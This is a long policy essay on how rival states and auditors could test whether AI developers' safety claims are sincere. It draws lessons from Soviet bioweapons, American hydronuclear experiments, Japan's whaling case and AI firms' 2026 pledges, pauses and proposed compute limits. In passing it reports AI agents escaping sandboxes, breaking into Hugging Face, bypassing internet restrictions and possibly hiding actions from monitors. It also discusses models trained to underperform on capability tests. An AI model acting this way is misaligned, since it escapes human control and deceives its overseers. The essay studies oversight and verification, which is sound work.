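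The editorial is right to give more weight to deeds than to words. Export controls cost American chip companies sales, so they are a costly signal that Washington is determined to keep its lead. They are weaker evidence about whether American concern for safety is sincere, because a government that feared dangerous AI and distrusted China would restrict chips, but so would one that only wanted to win.

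Chinese and American policy documents also mix safety and capability aims, so a suspicious reader can find support for whatever he expects. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* describes Chinese guidelines from October that call for AI to remain "safe, reliable and controllable" and for faster breakthroughs in strategically important technologies. The same month, Trump set up a task force to assess the risks of AI and recommend a federal response that would not weaken American leadership.

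### The dialogue agreed in September

The US and Chinese governments had been trying to discuss AI for three years. *世界周刊丨中美AI "拐点"？* (2026), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV News, traces the talks to the leaders' 2023 meeting in San Francisco, which led to a first official session in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, both presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

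They went further at the Washington summit in September 2026. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. It did not specify which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. According to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. Chinese accounts still call it an AI dialogue.

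Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, published proposals for the dialogue on 28 September. He wanted the two countries to define terms before agreeing on rules. Báo Mới's *Quản lý rủi ro AI* lists his examples: what level of autonomy makes a model dangerous, when a model's behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. He thought AI was changing too fast for a fixed line between safe and unsafe, and preferred to track the risk and adjust the response. His proposals would not require either country to share model weights or core technology.

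Agreed terms would make promises easier to test. A developer cannot bind itself with a promise to stop training at "dangerous autonomy" if each side can define the phrase as it likes. Liu's preference for adjustable limits weakens this advantage somewhat, since a developer can more easily excuse crossing a limit that can change.

Liu also asked American companies to disclose more about risk, because most of their leading models are closed and outsiders cannot examine them. China would welcome such disclosures even if it were racing, so the request reveals little about its intentions. Choi, in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, reports that Liu also asked for mature safety tools to become public goods, which could require China to give something up too. If China published its own tools first, a rival could check how useful they were.

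The incident channel may be more informative than the dialogue. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thought the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how it protects sensitive information, since a useful notice may reveal what a system can do. That disclosure could also make the notice a good signal, mainly when the other side would not have discovered the incident anyway. A government that reports an incident nobody else could have found admits a failure and exposes a capability, and a racing government would rather hide both.

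On 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but he didn't ask either side to trust the other's intentions.

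Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also includes the account from Xinhua, China's state news agency, in which Xi called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua's sentence covers all AI and does not mention the military. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

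It is unclear whether officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece dated 24 November, Gilad Abiri still said the next round was planned for that month. Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Under such requirements, each side could catch the other's developers in specific violations.

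## How earlier claims of defensive or scientific purpose were tested

Governments have argued before about whether a program served its stated purpose. The disputes over Soviet germ laboratories, American nuclear experiments and Japanese whaling lasted long enough and left enough documents to show which kinds of evidence helped outsiders decide.

### Soviet biology under civilian cover

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from making or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it allows work on vaccines and other protection. According to Leitenberg's *Biological Weapons Arms Control* (1996), the treaty had no provisions for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections on its territory at the time.

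The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks before the treaty took effect. By Kydd's standard this should have reassured Moscow, since a government that wanted such weapons would have kept them. Moscow either did not believe the United States had disarmed or took advantage of it. Most of the Soviet institutes that broke the treaty opened after it came into force in 1975.

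In 1986 the Soviet ambassador told a conference of treaty members that his country had no biological weapons and worked with microorganisms "exclusively for peaceful purposes", such as health and agriculture. A year later the Soviet Union declared five laboratories run by its Ministry of Defence. It left out much of the weapons program, which a second network of institutes carried out under Biopreparat. *Pathogen proliferation threats from the former Soviet bioweapons complex* lists Biopreparat under the Ministry of Medical and Microbiological Industries. Its scientists worked with viruses that a vaccine maker would also want to study, including smallpox and Ebola.

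Western governments suspected for decades that the Soviet Union had an offensive biological weapons program, but they could not prove it. An American intelligence estimate from 1963 described a large Soviet defensive program that "could lead to an offensive capability", and warned that vaccine plants could produce germs in quantity. From 1984 the US accused the Soviet Union every year of violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Proof came when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected in October 1989, according to a presentation by the University of Maryland's security studies centre, CISSM (2013). Mikhail Gorbachev still denied that there was a program when President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher raised it with him. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted only "a lag in implementing" the treaty, although American officials described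 the program as massive.

The United States, Britain and Russia then tried to settle the matter through visits. The first Western visit to a Soviet site had taken place in 1991. After meeting in Moscow in September 1992, the three governments declared that biological weapons "have no place in their armed forces", according to the State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992). Russia confirmed that it had ended offensive research. It also reported cutting staff in its military biology programs by half and research funding by 30 percent, although Yeltsin had promised in February that the work would stop entirely. Each side could in principle visit the other's non-military sites at any time, with unrestricted access, once negotiators had agreed the details.

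Under this agreement, British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994, according to Hansard, the record of the British Parliament. Leitenberg quotes a Washington Post report that they found a "substantial infrastructure with no commercial purpose", still linked to the military. This was evidence of past work, but the equipment could have been left over from an ended program or kept in reserve for an active one. In April 1996 the Pentagon could say only that Russia might be keeping the ability to produce biological weapons.

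Russia agreed in principle in May 1995 to admit visitors to its military laboratories, the sites that mattered most, but a year later none had been allowed in. Its written declarations did not help either. Anatoly Kuntsevich, the general whom Yeltsin had put in charge of ending the program, said there had never been any stockpiles, while the American government said there had. New defectors also told Western officials that parts of the program continued, so the visitors arrived expecting concealment.

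The visits were also badly suited to building trust. Colonel Franz, an American participant, recalled that the October 1994 talks involved haggling over how many laboratories each side could enter, how many inspectors could come and what the hosts could cover up. In an account published by the Virtual Biosecurity Center (2011), he regretted that the Americans had tried to force an admission and thought sending more scientists would have worked better. The US had also been reluctant to treat the process as mutual. In September 1992 an American official told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that Russia had 20 years of violations to answer for and the US had none.

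Third countries learned little. When a British member of Parliament asked in April 1994 about the state of Russia's germ warfare research, a minister replied that the agreement let the three governments exchange information only in confidence (Hansard 1994). Other governments had to decide whether to trust Britain and the United States, much as readers of METR's assessment have to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

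Outsiders eventually saw more by working alongside the scientists. The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reports that joint research and laboratory safety projects gave American officials routine access to former weapons sites, and that the complex was larger than most analysts had thought. This supports Franz's view, but the access came with American money that the institutes needed. A leading AI laboratory would not have that reason to let outsiders in.

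### American biodefence in 2001

An expert group that met from 1992 had the task, set out in a United Nations document, of finding measures that could show whether a country's germs were of types and in quantities that had no peaceful justification. In effect, the group was asking whether a program's contents matched its stated purpose. Its work led to negotiations on an inspection protocol, which the US rejected in 2001. Dando and Whitby (2024) quote the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, as saying that the traditional approach to verification was "not a workable structure for biological weapons".

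A few weeks later, on 4 September 2001, The New York Times reported on several secret American projects. The CIA had built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet and tested it without live germs. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from parts that anyone could buy, to see how easily a terrorist could do the same. It was also planning to recreate a genetically modified strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made, to find out whether the American vaccine protected against it.

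The US government said that nobody can defend against a weapon without understanding it. Critics replied that the treaty's permission for protective work covers germs and toxins, while a separate clause forbids devices designed to deliver them for hostile purposes. Whether a copy of a bomblet falls under that clause depends on why somebody built it, so examining the bomblet could not settle the argument. Critics also pointed out that the United States would have called the same projects a violation if it had found them in Iraq or Iran.

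No outside body inspected the projects. Officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such work secret had been one reason for rejecting the protocol. If so, a program that may have been entirely defensive helped prevent the inspections that could have shown it was defensive. The next conference of treaty members opened in November with accusations of biological weapons development. According to the Acronym Institute, the conference broke off in December after the US proposed ending the mandate of the group negotiating the protocol.

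In biology, harmless and threatening work look alike, and both use equipment found throughout hospitals, universities and industry. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compared 24 technologies and consider this combination especially bad for arms control. AI research has both features too.

### Tiny nuclear experiments during a test moratorium

The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October 1958, and the Soviet Union followed in November. In June 1959 two scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory reported that an accident might cause a nuclear explosion in several American weapons. A bomb's nuclear material sits next to high explosive, which a crash or fire could set off at a single point. A weapon is one-point safe if this produces no nuclear yield. The scientists' calculations suggested that the outcome depended on exactly where the detonation began, which earlier tests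 had not properly examined. This put the safety of four weapon systems in doubt.

*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes experiments that Los Alamos ran during the nuclear testing moratorium. The scientists replaced most of the nuclear material in a weapon and set off its explosive. They began with so little uranium or plutonium that no nuclear reaction could occur, then added a little more in each experiment until they detected a chain reaction that multiplied for a moment and died out. From this they could estimate how the complete weapon would behave. President Eisenhower approved the program in secret, on the condition that no reaction release more energy than one pound of high explosive. An official message to the laboratory stated that such an experiment was "not a nuclear weapon test" under the moratorium.

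Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments between January 1960 and 1961, and the Livermore laboratory carried out fewer in Nevada. Most released a hundredth of a pound or less, and the strongest released four tenths of a pound.

The Soviet government could not see any of this, because the experiments took place 50 to 100 feet underground at a remote site and were too small to detect from a distance. Eisenhower had said publicly that weapon research and "laboratory-type experiments" would continue during the moratorium, but Soviet analysts had almost no other information. Hardly anyone outside the laboratory noticed the experiments until Eisenhower's former science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, described them in his 1976 memoir.

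If Soviet intelligence had learned of the experiments in 1960, it would have found American bomb designers secretly detonating plutonium inside weapon parts, during a test moratorium, under a rule the designers had persuaded their own government to adopt. An official in Moscow could reasonably have concluded that the Americans were developing weapons under a safety label. The experiments did have benefits beyond safety, an example of capability spillover outside AI. Some improved the laboratory's data on how nuclear materials behave under pressure. The program also reassembled a testing team that had begun to disperse and preserved design skills that proved essential when full tests resumed.

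The yields would have been the best evidence for the American account. Thorn and Westervelt argue that experiments this small could contribute almost nothing to the design of new weapons of the type then entering service, because those depend on a fusion reaction that starts only after a much larger nuclear yield. The one-pound limit on yield, the gradual increases in material and the changes that followed would also have fitted the safety purpose well. Los Alamos modified one stockpiled weapon as a result of the experiments. When a bomber carrying weapons of this type later crashed at Palomares in Spain, the explosive in one of them went off without any nuclear yield. Thorn and Westervelt estimate that a significant nuclear explosion would have been more than a thousand times as likely without the change. They were writing for the laboratory that had run the program, and they wanted readers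 to conclude that a test ban is risky. The experiment with the highest yield, in June 1961, fits the safety purpose least well. It used a modified weapon of an older type, and they give no safety reason for it.

No rival examined this evidence. The program ended when the Soviet Union resumed full-scale testing on 1 September 1961. Its boundaries came up again in the late 1970s, when the Carter administration was negotiating a complete test ban with Britain and the Soviet Union and had to decide which experiments to allow. After a long internal dispute, it settled on a yield limit of 100 pounds, 250 times the largest yield in the Los Alamos experiments. A safety exemption based on the experiments the laboratories had actually done would have been much narrower.

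### Whaling for science

Japan had to defend in court its claim that its whaling was scientific. The whaling convention of 1946 lets a government issue special permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". In 1982 the convention's members voted to suspend commercial whaling. The suspension took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and Japan began a research program in the Antarctic the following season. In 2005 it replaced that program with a larger one, JARPA II, which aimed to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and model how whale species compete for food. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that JARPA II was commercial whaling presented as research.

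Outsiders could already see Japan's research plan and its calculations, because the convention requires governments to submit proposed permits to an international scientific committee before issuing them. They also knew how many whales were caught each year and that the meat was sold. Selling it was legal, and the Court did not treat the sales alone as proof of a commercial purpose.

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice first asked whether Japan's whaling program involved scientific research, and agreed that it broadly did. It then asked whether the program's design and implementation were reasonable for its stated aims. The court did not judge whether those aims were important, and did not need to know what Japanese officials privately wanted. An official could hope to keep the whaling industry alive and still issue a valid permit, but the research aims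 had to justify the scale of the killing on their own. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that its decisions had to be objectively reasonable.

The number of whales received the closest attention. JARPA II's plan called for about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double the old target, as well as 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Detecting a trend takes more animals if the trend is small or the study is short. In one of Japan's tables, detecting a certain fall in the pregnancy rate took 663 minke whales a year over six years, but only 87 a year over twelve. The longer study would have killed 1,044 whales instead of 3,978. Japan chose six years for minke whales and twelve for the other two species, although it wanted to study competition among all three. During the hearings, Japan changed its explanation for the six-year period, and its own expert called the choice "arbitrary".

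The International Court of Justice noted that choices like this one, most of them unexplained, kept leading to a figure of about 850, which supported Australia's suspicion that Japan had picked the total first and worked backwards. The target for fin whales was too low, because Japan's scientists had calculated that they needed at least 131 a year to detect one of the changes they were looking for. Japan caught 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in the first seven seasons, yet kept the same aims and targets.

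The next table lists the indicators the judges used, each with a similar question that an observer could ask about an AI program.

| Indicator | What the judges found in JARPA II | Question for an AI safety program |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of method | No study of whether Japan could kill fewer whales and use other methods more | Could a smaller or older model answer the question? |
| Scale | Minke target doubled, though the aims largely overlapped with the old program's | Did compute grow faster than the research questions? |
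| Sample size | Few reasons for the choices behind the total | Can the developer explain the number and size of its training runs? |
| Plan and practice | About 450 minke whales a year on average, against a target of 850 | Did the chips do what the plan described? |
| Time frame | No end date | Are there intermediate goals that the program could miss? |
| Scientific output | Two peer-reviewed papers, using nine whales, after the killing of about 3,600 | What has the program found out about its stated problem? |
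| Cooperation | Little sign of work with related projects | Do outside safety researchers use or check the results? |

The Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. Two of the dissenting judges objected to the test itself. Abraham (2014), in *Opinion dissidente de M. le juge Abraham*, argued that the words "for purposes of" require a court to examine the aims pursued, and that the majority had relied on an unstated presumption against Japan. He saw no obvious mismatch between the program's aims and its means. Yusuf, in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, thought that the scientific committee should judge the design. He also found it contradictory to call the program scientific research and then deny that it was for purposes of research.

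Yusuf's second objection is the weaker one, because a program can contain real research and still be much larger than the research needs, and the judges were looking for that excess. Abraham's complaint about the presumption is harder to dismiss. The Court conceded that missing explanations do not prove that a choice lacked a scientific reason, but in effect it counted them against Japan. A sincere developer with untidy records could lose under the same rule.

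Japan obeyed the order, then started a new Antarctic program in 2015 with a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### What the Court's test would ask of an AI program

The test suits AI research because a rival can apply it without knowing the developer's intentions. The rival could ask whether the amount of computing, the choice of models and the results make sense for the problem the developer says it is working on.

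Anthropic's August experiment used five agents for each of ten faults, for up to 48 hours, or at most 2,400 agent-hours. A laboratory with 3,000 agents on alignment could do that much work in 48 minutes, and the equivalent of nearly 11,000 such experiments in a year. There may be good reasons for using so many agents, such as tests on full-size models or research questions without a clear score. But a developer that could not give any would be in Japan's position, with a total that its stated aims do not explain.

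A rival would learn more from a mismatch than from a match. Suppose 95 percent of sincere developers would pass the test, and so would 70 percent of racing developers with careful cover stories. If a rival started out 50 percent confident that a developer was sincere, a failure would lower that to 14 percent, while a pass would raise it only to 58 percent. Racing developers would also get better at passing with practice. Japan's planners needed years to produce a research plan, and a statistician still found gaps in it. In an afternoon, research agents could write a detailed justification, with consistent calculations, for almost any amount of compute.

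The whaling case was also easier to judge. Japan did not need 850 dead whales for its science, so the commercial product was visible as excess. But AI safety research can produce capability gains even when it is no larger than its safety purpose requires. The hydronuclear experiments are a closer parallel, because they suited their safety purpose well and still preserved the skills of weapon designers. An AI program could likewise pass every test in the table and still give a rival state good reason to worry.

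The other difference is that AI research leaves few physical traces of its purpose. A whaling fleet needs a factory ship, which protesters can follow, and it brings home meat. Visitors to Russia in 1993 could still see the buildings of a program that was supposed to have ended. A chip looks the same after a month of alignment research as after a month of capability research. The developer can alter or delete the logs it holds, and it can move the finished model to another building unnoticed.

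Japan lost the whaling case mainly because of its own documents. The judges compared the research plan it had submitted in advance with the number of whales it caught. AI laboratories record their experiments in far more detail than whalers do, but they have no duty to submit a plan before they start, and outsiders have no independent count, like the catch, to check a plan against.

The judges also had time, since they ruled more than eight years after Japan issued the first JARPA II permits. By contrast, Claude took six months to go from leading almost none of Anthropic's research work to leading a large part of it.

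## Pledges, pauses and limits that others can check

The judges in the whaling case could compare Japan's targets with its catch. OpenAI also gave outsiders a number in July 2023, when it announced a Superalignment team to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem. It wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on a very large scale, so the pledge was an early public commitment to automated safety research.

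By May 2024 OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team and was reassigning the remaining staff of about 25. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who agreed that it never received close to 20 percent. Managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. Tech Brew reports that the New Yorker later found the team got only about 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware.

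OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but it could have argued that it had not yet broken its pledge. One of his sources said the company never explained how it would count the 20 percent. The table shows three possible readings for a hypothetical company with 100,000 chips in July 2023.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total in chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
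| 20% every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% for three years, the rest at the end | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

If OpenAI meant to use most of the compute at the end of the pledge period, nobody can show a breach before July 2027. OpenAI also promised the compute to the problem, not to the team, and expected many teams to contribute, so it could count compute used elsewhere in the company toward the pledge. The 20 percent applied only to chips secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's stock of chips had tripled every year since then, a fifth of the 2023 stock would have been less than 1 percent of the total by July 2026.

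Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later reaffirmed the pledge as at least 20 percent of the company's computing resources for "safety measures", according to The Decoder. This version covers a larger pool of compute but defines its purpose more vaguely. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitors. A company that counts monitoring as a safety measure could therefore meet much of the restated pledge without doing any alignment research.

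Employees could see the shortfall, but rival laboratories and governments had no way to. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and was removing it. Most of the sources thought the shortfall had worsened after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence in the company, though one said the team had been short of chips from the start.

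### What the pauses of 2026 stopped

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used to promise that it would pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). An outsider would struggle to check that condition, because the size of a lead depends on models that neither company has released.

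The rewrite also shows that rules bind a company only weakly when it can change them itself. Still, a racing developer could have left the promise in place and ignored it, so withdrawing it openly is slight evidence of good faith.

On 14 August Anthropic said that a pause on its most capable models would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's decision to pause, and notes that the two companies could end up on different release schedules while both prepared to go public. By 31 August Anthropic had reported a partial pause of its own. It disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for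 several weeks. Cyber evaluations measure how dangerous a model is, so halting them as a precaution reduced safety testing, and a rival counting such tests would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic had become less cautious.

OpenAI had paused more of its work. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it suspended research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the newest models the company planned to release. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI delayed its largest planned run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

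Jobs using Astra could resume only after OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments. Safety and alignment jobs were not fully exempt, but the company moved them first, and it alone decided which jobs counted as safety or alignment work. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, when it was over, so nobody outside could have checked it while it lasted. A rival watching power use would probably have missed it too, since OpenAI's own figures for that month show chips moving to other models while the total barely changed.

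The September pause was broader. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that an agent in a training run had bypassed the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The Press Trust of India quoted OpenAI's decision to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. During the pause, OpenAI still had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments to test its defences. Agents need tools for that, so OpenAI either exempted this work or used weaker models. The agents found unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. An outsider watching them would have had good reason to think OpenAI was practising attacks.

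This work left one piece of evidence that others can examine. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its maintainers released updated versions and published a record of the flaw. That record supports OpenAI's account of what its agents were doing, but it can't show that training had stopped.

OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning on its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had announced the pause about five days late, and it announced the restart 22 days late, on 23 October. In the 33 days from the start of the pause to 23 October, a rival that relied on these announcements would have known for only about six days whether OpenAI was training its frontier models.

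Outside evaluators with better access also had to rely on OpenAI's word for some things. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot project earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes.

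The pauses are weak evidence of sincerity. There is no reason to doubt that they caused the "great cost and delays to frontier research" that OpenAI described, but any company whose agents had broken into somebody else's servers would want to stop and repair its defences, whether it was racing or not. Holding the largest run until there was more evidence of alignment is a somewhat better sign, because a racing developer would have wanted to restart as soon as the security holes were closed.

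### Reserving chips for customers

All these pledges and pauses left the developer to decide what counted as safety work. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed several limits that auditors could check without knowing what any research was for. The simplest would require a developer to use at least a set share of its compute, for example 70 percent, to serve outside customers. The developer could use the rest for research of any kind. At 100 percent the requirement becomes a pause, because the developer must leave idle any chip that isn't serving a customer.

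An auditor would need the access of a privileged employee to confirm that the computing jobs a company records as serving customers really do so. The auditor could compare the company's records with customers' own bills and usage records, but research has no outside party that keeps such records. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties.

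A racing developer would have several ways round the limit:

- It could have a friendly outside company buy access to its model, generate training data with it and send the data back. It could also train on the logs of its ordinary customers. The AI Futures Project would ban both practices, so auditors would have to check the sources of training data too.
- Before a full pause, it could generate a large stock of data to train on afterwards. Its engineers could also use the pause to make existing models cheaper to run.
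- It could grow. A company that cuts research from 60 percent of its chips to 30 percent, and doubles the number of chips, does as much research as before.

A rival government would also want to know who the customers are. If the defence ministry of the developer's country bought most of the 70 percent, the limit would have moved chips from research to military use, which would do little to reassure the rival.

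The AI Futures Project would combine the 70 percent customer minimum with 25 percent for safety research that the developer must publish, leaving 5 percent for capability research. Its model assumes a spillover of 0.2, meaning that safety research advances capabilities as much as capability research with a fifth of the chips would. This adds the equivalent of 5 percent and doubles the effective share of capability research to 10 percent. At a spillover of 0.8, the safety research would add 20 percent, for an effective share of 25 percent. Whatever the true spillover, the customer minimum limits the effective share to 30 percent.

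### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

Another option is to restrict AI agents instead of chips. Developers could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training some minimum time earlier, perhaps nine months. They could still sell their newest models to the public, so customers would get them before the company's own researchers did, the reverse of what usually happens today. The AI Futures Project also likes the rule because it delays the point at which models could sabotage research or pass their own aims on to the next model.

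If the rule had applied to Anthropic in August 2026, its research agents could have used only models that had finished training by November 2025. The share of research work that Claude led would then probably have been much closer to February's level than to August's 26 percent. Some of the rise since February may have come from better tools and from staff learning to work with agents.

The rule is more restrictive when progress is faster. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubled every four months, nine-month-old models could complete tasks about a fifth as long as the newest models could. If it doubled once a year, they could complete tasks about 60 percent as long. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect it to hold them back only a little.

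An auditor would have to establish how old a model is and whether its work counts as AI research. The age is easier to establish. The auditor could hash the model's weights on the day training ended, as Anthropic hashes its descriptions of software flaws, and compare the result with the hash of the model that the agents are using. Any further training would change the hash, and the rule would have to restart the clock when it did. Otherwise a developer could apply its newest post-training methods to an old base model and still count it as old. Post-training methods made a great difference in the TrainExplorer experiments.

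Deciding what counts as AI research takes judgement, but the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do it by looking at what the models are doing. This is easier than separating safety from capability research, because the August alignment agents and the PostTrainBench agents would both count as AI research. Some cases would still be hard to judge. An engineer might ask the newest model to repair software that serves customers, then use the same software for training runs. The newest model could also write a detailed technical plan, labelled as product work, for older agents to carry out.

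### Tracking overall capability

Neither limit controls what a developer achieves, because a good idea can raise capability without using more chips or newer agents. The AI Futures Project wants the government to measure capability directly and adjust the limits to the results. It suggests using a single score, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and adding private tests that developers can't prepare for. The auditors would also need results for the company's unreleased models. If capability rose too fast, the government could raise the share reserved for customers.

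A measure of capability would be especially useful to a rival state because it shows what a program can do. It would also expose some ways of evading the other limits, because a company that doubled its chips or laundered training data through a customer would still produce stronger models.

A company could train its models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project proposes that auditors train the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out any hidden skills, and have AI systems search the company's research records for attempts to make the model underperform. The company could also hide its best model from the auditors, so they would need a full list of its training runs.

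The measurements would also be uncertain. Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could only place the company's acceleration within a wide range. A government that adjusted the limits every few months would partly be reacting to measurement error.

The AI Futures Project regards all these measures as proxies for risk, which is what it wants to limit. Its preferred system would have independent assessors estimate the chance that a company causes a catastrophe, and the government would impose a ceiling of perhaps 1 percent a month. A company could then move faster if it could show that this was safe. But companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. Outsiders also could not check the estimates. Compute is a cruder measure, but they could check it, and a false figure would be easier to prove.

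### The trouble with exemptions

A full pause would stop safety research too. The nine-month rule would let it continue, but only with older agents. The rule would have prohibited Chen and colleagues' August experiment, in which agents found better alignment training methods than people proposed, because the experiment used a model less than nine months old.

An exemption for safety research would again require auditors to tell safety work from capability work. It would also be easy to abuse, because a laboratory can redirect its agents so quickly that an auditor's approval of a project could be out of date within a day.

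The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from the nine-month rule, but it would have no exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. As a compromise, it suggests allowing safety research only on a fixed share of compute, with the results published.

People disagree about how much a rule without exemptions would harm safety. Some people who favour pauses think the most valuable safety research doesn't need the newest models, because a method that works only on current systems won't protect anyone from later ones. Others reply that agents will soon do most research, so weaker agents would slow safety work, and that researchers have to test each method on every new generation of models. Both could be right about different kinds of research. A strict rule would do little harm to theory and small experiments but a lot to work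 like the August experiment.

Dropping the exemption for safety research is probably the right choice for the nine-month rule, but the case is weaker for monitoring and testing. A company can't test a new model without running it, so the rule has to distinguish a model that researchers are studying from one that is helping them. Monitoring has a natural limit because its volume should follow the volume of activity being monitored. If a company's monitors normally used 20 percent as much compute as the agents they watched and that figure rose to 60 percent, an auditor could ask why without having to determine what the monitoring was for. OpenAI cautions that the compute needed for monitoring varies a lot between kinds of job, so the figure could only be a reason to ask questions.

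Limits on compute interfere with safety research less than limits on models do. Anthropic spent about 6 percent of its research compute on safety in July. If a required minimum share of compute for customers had halved its research compute, it could have kept every safety job running by cutting only other research. Only a minimum close to 100 percent would force it to give up safety work.

### Which developer a limit hurts more

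By Kydd's standard, a limit reassures a rival if keeping it means giving up something that a racing developer needs and a sincere one can do without. Suppose two developers each have 100,000 chips and use 60,000 for research. The sincere developer splits its research chips equally between safety and capability, and the racing developer uses all of its research chips for capability. Both agree to use at least 70 percent of their chips to serve customers, which leaves each with 30,000 for research. The sincere developer can keep its whole safety program, while the racing developer loses half of the work it cares about.

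This limit is a better signal than a safety budget, because spillover does not weaken it and the auditor never has to decide what counts as safety research. But a racing developer may make up part of its loss by serving customers and spending the income on more chips. Real companies also do not divide their research equally between safety and capabilities. Even a sincere company that spent 6 percent of its research compute on safety would lose almost as much as a racing developer. It might refuse the limit for ordinary commercial reasons, so a refusal would prove little about its intentions.

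A limit is evidence of a developer's motives only if the developer can decline it. Once the law requires a customer minimum, sincere and racing companies will both comply, so a rival learns nothing about their motives. The rival may not need to, because the limit holds back both kinds of company. A legal requirement suits a rival laboratory better, since it wants assurance that its competitors have slowed down, whatever they think of safety. A voluntary limit that only careful companies kept would leave them behind, which is why IFP wants policies that do not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.

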